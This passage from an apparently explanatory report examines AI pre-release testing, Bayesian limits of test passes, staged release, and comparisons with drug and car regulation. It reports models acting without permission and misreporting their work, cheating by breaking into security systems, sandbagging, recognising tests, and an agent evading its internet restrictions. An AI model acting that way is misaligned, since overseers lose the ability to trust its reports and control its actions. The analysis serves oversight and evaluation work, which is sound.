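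AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked software outside its task had less effect. OpenAI knew about the problem, since it published the finding in the system card, and launched anyway. OpenAI's own test had a more reassuring result. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks on which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Both results may be accurate, because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test.

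OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. It sometimes carried on without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorized behavior. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

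Jain said the model hadn't quite met OpenAI's standard. Because the company hasn't published that standard, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed condition or managers decided against a launch after seeing the results. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism for its agents' break-ins at the time, and might otherwise have been more tolerant.

### What a pass proves

When a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, the danger becomes less likely, but how much less depends on the test. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let *s* be the chance that the test detects it if it is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous anyway is

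*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose *p* is 10%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 5%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 safe models, 45 fail by mistake and 855 pass. So 875 models pass, and 20 of those, or about 2.3%, are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, it misses 60, and the share of passing models that are dangerous rises to about 6.6%. The developer would see the same pass with either test, though the remaining risk is almost three times as high with the weaker one.

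The chance that a model is dangerous after passing a test also depends on the estimate before the test. If the previous model came close to the threshold, its successor might have a 50% chance of crossing it. A pass on the better test would then leave a 17% chance that the new model is dangerous.

A failed test is also less conclusive than it looks. If the test detects 80% of unsafe models, 125 of the 1,000 models fail, and 45 of those are safe. A developer can therefore have good reason to question a failure, but may be tempted to question only failures.

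A pass can be weaker evidence of safety if the developer can retest after failing. Suppose a developer retrains a dangerous model after each failure without fixing the danger, and allows itself three attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once. A pass within three attempts lowers the original 10% estimate of danger to about 5%. Developers can still repair models that fail, but they should disclose how many versions failed first and check the repair with tests they didn't use while making it.

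These numbers are illustrative. Evaluators can only estimate the detection rate of a test for a capability that has never caused a disaster, for example by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether testers find it. OpenAI's practice of treating any single measurement of capability as a lower bound is therefore sensible.

### Why tests miss dangers

Short test windows, like Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, are the simplest cause. Developers also run short of time in their own testing. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower work by human experts when the advisory group asks for it. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late so that its staff could get better performance out of the model. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That made each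 round better, but left more time for a capability to appear between rounds.

Poor elicitation also makes tests less likely to detect what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model. Elicitation takes more compute now than it did then, and even with a large token budget, AISI didn't see everything Mythos Preview could do.

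Developers also change models after the tests. Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4 did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. It therefore based its safety rating on the highest score of any version, which guards against relying on an unusually weak one. But a model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, if the developer gives it new tools or more freedom. Twenty-six days after Astra's launch, on September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant new feature makes the previous assessment inapplicable, and OpenAI decides when it does.

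Evaluation awareness is probably the hardest problem to fix. When Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of its behavioral tests of Opus 4 in 2025, it found 5 in which the model seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 18 times in the same simulated environments. Most of the remarks came late in outlandish scenarios, after Anthropic had already seen how the model behaved, so the company reasonably concluded that the tests were still quite informative. But the figures are minimums, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

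By 2026 good test results were much less reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra often recognized Apollo's tests and GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of knowing it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, a good result gives little information about how it will behave when customers use it.

A model that recognizes a test might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo found that the early version of Opus 4 could do this when it read that high scores would lead its developer to remove its abilities or withdraw it. Anthropic then looked for similar reasoning in its weapons, hacking and AI research tests of the model, and found it only in a test about making influenza virus. In about 2% of transcripts, the model planned to give less detail to avoid causing harm, although Anthropic had tried to remove that reluctance for the test.

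If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI's framework lets testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume the highest level of capability that the evidence allows. Both remedies require someone to suspect the problem, which may now be difficult because GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to. That result doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

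Running more tests doesn't necessarily help when a model can tell that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and two tests each detect 80% of dangerous models. If the tests miss dangerous models independently, passing both reduces that chance to about 0.5%. But if the model recognizes both tests and behaves well in each, passing the second adds no evidence that it is safe. Evaluators then learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as training records or the model's behavior during real work.

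### Staged release or a single decision

A developer can release a model while restricting some of its capabilities. OpenAI offered Astra widely but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. It also launched Astra with deliberately strict safeguards that it planned to loosen over time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

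Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something, and each stage also serves as a further test. In the example above, a model that passed still had a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If a preview has a 50% chance of exposing a danger that exists, a preview that exposes none lowers that figure to about 1.2%. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem in a preview, because the model is in real use.

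Preview customers are a poor sample of the public. Developers choose them because they seem trustworthy, so they are unlikely to discover what a criminal could do with the model. Their use is much more likely to show that a model exceeds its instructions than to show how easily someone could misuse it. A small group may also never encounter a rare fault. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

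Staging also makes it less clear when the developer has decided to release the model. Someone has to approve a single release on a particular day, using particular evidence, but a staged rollout can widen access a little at a time without anyone asking whether the release as a whole is acceptable. In its September 1 post, OpenAI promised defenders wider access to Astra's cyber features but didn't name a result that would trigger it. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing, before the first stage, the conditions under which it would expand, hold or withdraw access.

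A developer can run a closed preview of an open-weight model first, but releasing the weights is still a single decision. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for that reason, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### The comparison with drugs

People who want governments to approve AI models before release often have something like drug regulation in mind. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The company pays for the trials, which usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands. FDA staff then examine the evidence, typically for ten months or more. The FDA can refuse approval, but it bases its decision largely on tests run by the company.

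The main lesson for AI from drug regulation is that the company bears the burden of proof. A drug stays off the market if its trials are inconclusive, whereas an AI developer that can't rule out a danger may add safeguards and launch the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models and the tools around them. A ten-month review would also last four times as long as the gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Drug trials mostly measure harm to the patient, which researchers can count. The worst harm from an AI model would fall on people other than the user, perhaps because of a determined attacker, and researchers cannot run a controlled trial of a terrorist attack. AI models, unlike drugs, can also behave differently when they detect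 that they are being tested.

Even a strict approval system misses some risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. AI models change faster than drugs, so they need monitoring after release even more.

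### The comparison with cars

In the United States, the government sets safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. Officials buy and test some cars afterward, and can order a recall if they find a violation or a dangerous defect. This system is closer to how developers release AI models now, and it lets products reach customers quickly.

But carmakers certify against public standards, such as how well a car must protect its occupants in a crash at a given speed. No similar standard exists for whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The developer writes the test, sets the passing mark and announces the result. Recalls also rely on a defect causing several separate accidents, early enough for officials to prevent most of the others. That works for faulty brakes, but a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus might do most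 of its damage the first time.

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a warning about evaluation awareness. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. American regulators, who do approve cars' emissions before sale, had certified them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, while an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, checking ordinary use can reveal what an official test misses.

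Closed models are easier to recall than cars in that a developer can replace a model for everyone at once, while many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. Open-weight models can't be recalled at all. Even with a closed model, someone has to notice the fault and act on it. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). In September, with better monitoring, an alert came 15 minutes after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.
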